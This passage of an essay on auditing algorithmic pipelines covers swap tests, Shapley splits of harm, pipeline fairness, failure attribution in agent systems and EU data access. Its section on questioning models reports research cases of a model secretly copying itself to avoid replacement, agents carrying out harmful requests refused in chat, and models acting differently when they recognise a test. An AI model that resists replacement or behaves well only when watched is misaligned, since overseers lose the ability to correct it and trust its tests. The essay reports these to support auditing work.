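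To test a score or label, the auditor shows it to caseworkers on a random selection of files and hides it on the rest. The difference in decisions between the two groups is its influence. The auditor must also measure outcomes to tell whether that influence helps or harms, because caseworkers who follow a good score will make better decisions. The same comparison works for a single fact, as in the company filings test, which measured how much adding a risk paragraph changed decisions.

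Hiding a score can fail as a test if other evidence reveals it, as happened in the Bitcoin pipeline. Changing the score and leaving the evidence alone gave a clearer answer there. This is easy to do with a language model, but with human caseworkers it means showing them false scores, so the test should use old files, where nobody's grant depends on the answer.

### Swapping components and dividing the harm

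A swap test gives the most direct answer. The auditor runs the same applications through a reference ranker, here one that sorts by eviction date, and compares outcomes. The auditor can also replace the decider, for example with a procedure in which two caseworkers read each file. The table gives the share of urgent, qualified applicants who get no grant.

| | Current caseworkers | Reference caseworkers |
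| --- | --- | --- |
| Current ranker | 20% | 17% |
| Reference ranker | 8% | 4% |

Replacing both the ranker and the caseworkers reduces harm by 16 percentage points, from 20% to 4%. The ranker's share of that reduction depends on which component the auditor replaces first. If the ranker is replaced first, harm falls from 20% to 8%, so the ranker accounts for 12 points and the caseworkers for the remaining 4. If the caseworkers are replaced first, harm falls from 20% to 17%, so they account for 3 points and the ranker for 13.

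Neither order is more correct than the other. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, takes the average over all orders:

ranker = (12 + 13) / 2 = 12.5

caseworkers = (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5

The two shares add up to 16. The 4% of harm that remains with both references in place is in neither share, and may come from missing documents or a shortage of money. These figures exclude the filter's wrongful rejections because the test started with the 2,000 applications that the filter let through.

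The split also depends heavily on the references. Suppose the auditor compares the current caseworkers with a larger team that reads all 2,000 files before awarding anything. The order hardly matters for that team, so harm might be 6% with the current ranker and 4% with the reference ranker. Replacing the ranker first still gives it 12 points, but replacing it second gives it only 2. Its share is now 7 points and the caseworkers' share is 9. The caseworkers now have the larger share of the harm, even though the charity's actual ranker and caseworkers are the same as before.

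A software supplier would prefer the second comparison, and a caseworkers' union would prefer the first. No neutral reference settles the matter, but some are more useful than others. If the charity could never afford the larger team, a comparison with it does little to help the charity decide what to do next. The auditor should choose references that the organisation could realistically adopt and, as with the fixed model in a router test, do so before seeing the results. Publishing all four percentages lets readers work out other splits.

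Detecting small differences takes many cases. If 500 different applicants go through each combination, the fall from 20% to 17% has a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 8 points, so it could easily be chance. Putting the same applicants through every combination reduces the noise, but a different caseworker then has to judge each applicant each time, because someone who has already seen a file can't judge it afresh. The number of combinations doubles with each extra component, from 8 for three components to 1,024 for ten. Testing 1,024 combinations is practical with software but not with human deciders.

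All of these results apply to the versions tested. A model update reversed one shopping agent's preference between rows, and Meta changed Facebook's ranker partway through an experiment on it. The easiest precaution is to keep a set of old cases, rerun them after every update and count how many decisions change. Old cases gradually stop resembling new ones, so the auditor also has to refresh the set.

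### Why it is not enough for each component to pass

Suppose the charity's filter, ranker and caseworkers each pass people from one group at 0.9 times the rate for another. The ratios multiply, so the first group's overall pass rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, times the other's. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact in hiring. By that standard, the whole system would fail even though each component would pass.

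Testing parts separately can also raise a false alarm. In an example from Bower and colleagues, 90 people from a majority and 10 from a minority apply for two jobs. The company interviews 20 of them, on average 15 from the majority and 5 from the minority, so minority applicants are three times as likely to get an interview. It then hires minority interviewees at a third of the rate of majority interviewees. On average it hires 1.8 people from the majority and 0.2 from the minority, which is 2% of each group. An audit of the interviews alone would find a large bias toward the minority, and an audit of the hiring alone would find a large bias against it, although both groups had the same chance of a job.

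Multiplying ratios works when one stage passes people on to the next, but some components interact in other ways. Dwork and Ilvento consider two advertisers competing for the only advert slot on a website. Suppose that Ann and Beth are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advert 80% of the time. A household goods shop bids for Ann 60% of the time and for Beth 10%, because Ann buys more of what it sells, and it outbids the employer whenever both bid. Ann sees the job advert with probability 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, and Beth with probability 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

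An auditor who tested the employer's bidding would find that it treats the two women identically. The shop has an ordinary commercial reason for its own bids. The gap appears only when the two sets of bids are combined, and it is partly caused by the shop, which has nothing to do with hiring. Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen for any two such tasks, whatever rule the website uses to break ties. They cite evidence of a similar effect in real advertising, where adverts meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because some groups' attention was in high demand.

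They also offer a fix that doesn't change either advertiser's system. The website first picks an advertiser at random, then lets only that advertiser bid. With equal odds, Ann and Beth would each see the job advert 40% of the time, but the space would sometimes stay empty when the other advertiser would have filled it.

*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that a pipeline with just two stages can be arbitrarily unfair even though each stage is fair by itself. Its example is a company that hires a team and later promotes the best performer. Suppose two equally good candidates have the same chance of being hired, but one is always hired alongside a star and the other alongside weaker colleagues. When hired, the first is never promoted and the second always is. To find the problem, an auditor needs a log of which people passed through together, not just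 each person's pass rate.

Checking outcomes by group can miss a similar problem. According to Dwork and Ilvento, an employer that checks its hiring by race and by gender may not notice that it treats parents of a particular race and gender badly. They conclude that tests of a system's components can't safely show that the system is fair or unfair without an understanding of the whole system.

Component tests are still useful. They take little effort to run, and they can catch a filter that is broken whatever comes after it, such as one that rejects every application with a foreign postcode. But an auditor should measure the whole pipeline's outcomes and use component tests and swaps to look for the cause of any problem.

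### Asking a model how it would behave

Some upstream components are language models, and the quickest way to audit one is to ask it questions. An auditor could describe two applicants and ask which one the model would rank first, or ask whether it would ever hide a file from a caseworker. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such answers are poor evidence of what the model does as an agent.

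Their reason is that answering a questionnaire is very different from acting as an agent. In a questionnaire, the model typically gets a short description that states the moral problem plainly, picks from a few ready-made answers and never faces the consequences. An agent gets long, messy input, builds its own sequence of actions, reacts to what happens and relies on memory and planning that the scaffold supplies. In one of their examples, the questionnaire scenario is that the model will be replaced tomorrow, and the question is whether it would secretly copy itself. As an agent, the same model would have to infer that it was being replaced from an email about an upgrade, which arrives among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy.

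Models often change their answers when the wording changes but the meaning does not. If a model gives two different predictions of its behaviour in the same situation, at least one must be wrong.

Some of the cited experiments compare chat and agentic settings directly. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry out the same requests when a scaffold turns them into agents. In another experiment, standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. This is consistent with the finding that a model refused less often when researchers added tool descriptions to its prompt.

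Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the question still open. For some models and behaviours, the answers may predict actions quite well. An auditor with access to the scaffold can check this for a particular system by asking the questions, running the agent on matching cases and comparing the answers with the actions. The scaffold has to be the one in use, because the same model can behave differently in another. Even then, the test runs may not match real use, since a model may also act differently when it recognises a test.

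### Finding the step that failed in an agent system

Developers of agent systems often start with a failed task and a log of what each component did. Researchers have built tools that use such logs to identify the component at fault. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual measures of their accuracy. Step accuracy is how often a tool picks the exact step whose error caused the failure. Agent accuracy is how often it picks the right component, even if it picks the wrong step.

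*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such tools on 220 failures from three agent systems. Two used teams of agents, and the third was a single coding agent with separate modules. Human experts had labelled the component and the step responsible for each failure. The best log-reading tools were agents that could look up parts of the log as needed.

| What the tool had | Right component | Right step |
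| --- | --- | --- |
| Each component's outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full log, including inputs | 66% | 30% |
| Full log and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |
| Full log, without the task's correct answer | 59% | 26% |

Logging inputs helped much more than rerunning the system. An older benchmark recorded only outputs, and Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably explain at least 21% of its failures.

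Even with everything logged, the tools picked the wrong step about two thirds of the time. The models that Chen and colleagues compared, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, are no longer current, so today's tools may do better. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which reports the best step accuracy on the older benchmark, still found step accuracy markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method it compared. Part of the difficulty is that the right answer isn't always clear. The experts who labelled the 220 failures didn't always agree at first, and they agreed less about the step than about the component.

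The labels also depend on how blame is assigned, and Chen and colleagues assign it to the point at which failure became inevitable. If a retriever supplies a false document and a later fact-checking component fails to catch the error, the label goes to the checker. That is reasonable for a developer who wants the checker to catch such errors. But a swap test might show that a better retriever would have prevented more failures than a better checker. An auditor who relied on such labels would therefore tend to find less harm upstream.

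*AgenTracer* (2025) comes closer to a swap test. It replays a failed run, replaces individual actions with correct ones and looks for the replacement that turns the failure into a success. This tests a cause instead of inferring it from the log. However, the method needs a source of correct actions, and a language model may act differently on each run even when nothing has been changed.

All of these methods work only after somebody has noticed a failure. If an agent books an acceptable hotel because a much better one never reached it, the log shows a completed task.

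### People who adapt and people who could be harmed

A swap test reuses old applications, but people might have written them differently for the new ranker. If the charity starts sorting by eviction date, advice centres will soon tell everyone to put the date at the top, and a few applicants will exaggerate. The fall in harm from 20% to 8% could then shrink, or it could grow if clearer dates make urgent cases easier to recognise.

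The auditor can allow for this with a longer trial that assigns one of the two rankers to each town rather than to each applicant, so that advisers have time to adjust to a single ranker. This trial is less precise, because 20 towns give only 20 units to compare, however many people apply. For many systems it will be more practical to run the quick test first and measure again a year after the change.

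A more serious objection is that experiments can hurt people. Shuffling the charity's live list could push a family facing eviction on Friday to the bottom. Testing caseworkers on old files avoids this because their answers don't affect anyone, but they may take less care. Another safe option is to run the new ranker in the background and log the order it would have produced. This shows how often the two rankers disagree, but not what the caseworkers would have done with the new order.

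When a live test is necessary, the auditor can randomise only near-ties. If the ranker gives two families almost the same score, choosing between them at random puts neither at much of a disadvantage. The result applies only to near-ties. The auditor can also agree in advance to stop the trial if one group does clearly worse.

Auditors have to weigh these risks against the risks of leaving a component untested. Patients in hospitals that used the Epic Sepsis Model were exposed to its mistakes before any independent researcher had counted those mistakes.

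### Outsiders and the Digital Services Act

Everything so far assumes an auditor with access to the system. Outsiders can send in matched job applications or ask volunteers to install a browser extension, but they see only the system's output and can't sample what a platform's ranker left out. Auditing social media from outside has become harder. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024.

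The EU's Digital Services Act is the most ambitious attempt to open these systems to outside scrutiny. It covers online platforms of every size, but its strictest rules are for very large platforms and search engines, those that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. Their extra duties include assessing the risks their algorithms create, paying for independent audits, explaining their algorithms to regulators, and giving researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the group of very large services, as a search engine.

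The audits have produced some adverse findings. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub's auditor rejected that argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. So an auditor can fail a platform that pays it, but Pornhub has not yet changed its practice in response.

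These documents compare each company with the risks that the Act describes. Scott and Jahangir stress that the documents don't address whether the companies are keeping users safe. Some of the figures also lack a number needed to interpret them. For example, TikTok reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it is unclear what share of all its AI-generated videos that represents, so nobody can work out the recall of its labelling.

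Access to data could fill such gaps. Article 40 of the Act creates one route for public data and another, Article 40(4), for data that platforms don't publish. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, says the second route covers data such as personalised recommendation histories, which an auditor of rankers would want. National regulators vet the researchers, and Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, does most of this work. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, it was responsible for 15 of the 25 very large services when the second route opened.

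The second route opened on 28 October 2025 and has produced little so far. In a survey by the Irish regulator, reported by Mason Hayes & Curran, 103 researchers planned a total of 602 requests in the first year. Regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still not approved any in mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

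Auditors may be unable to get the data they need. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a refused application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The researchers applied on the day the access route opened and were refused on 19 February 2026. Their application failed on five of seven points, including data security and independence from commercial interests. They had not proved that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

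Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own preparation. They treated the request like a grant application, but it is a legal procedure that the whole university has to take part in, and they applied before the regulators had published much guidance. They accept that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards. The low number of approvals may therefore partly reflect a slow start, and later applicants can learn from the first ones. But if two experienced academics and their colleague could not complete the procedure, most small research groups probably couldn't either.

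The Commission has gone further in enforcing the simpler duty to share public data. It has fined X and accepted binding commitments from AliExpress. It also approved X's plan for complying with the Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

The platforms' own experiments would be the most helpful data. Platforms constantly run A/B tests, which show different versions of a feature to randomly chosen users, and many of these are already swap tests of a ranker. Bruns reports that researchers have asked for the results. However, to request non-public data, researchers have to describe data they have never seen. The Act requires platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but these are still superficial, so researchers have to guess which tests a platform has run.
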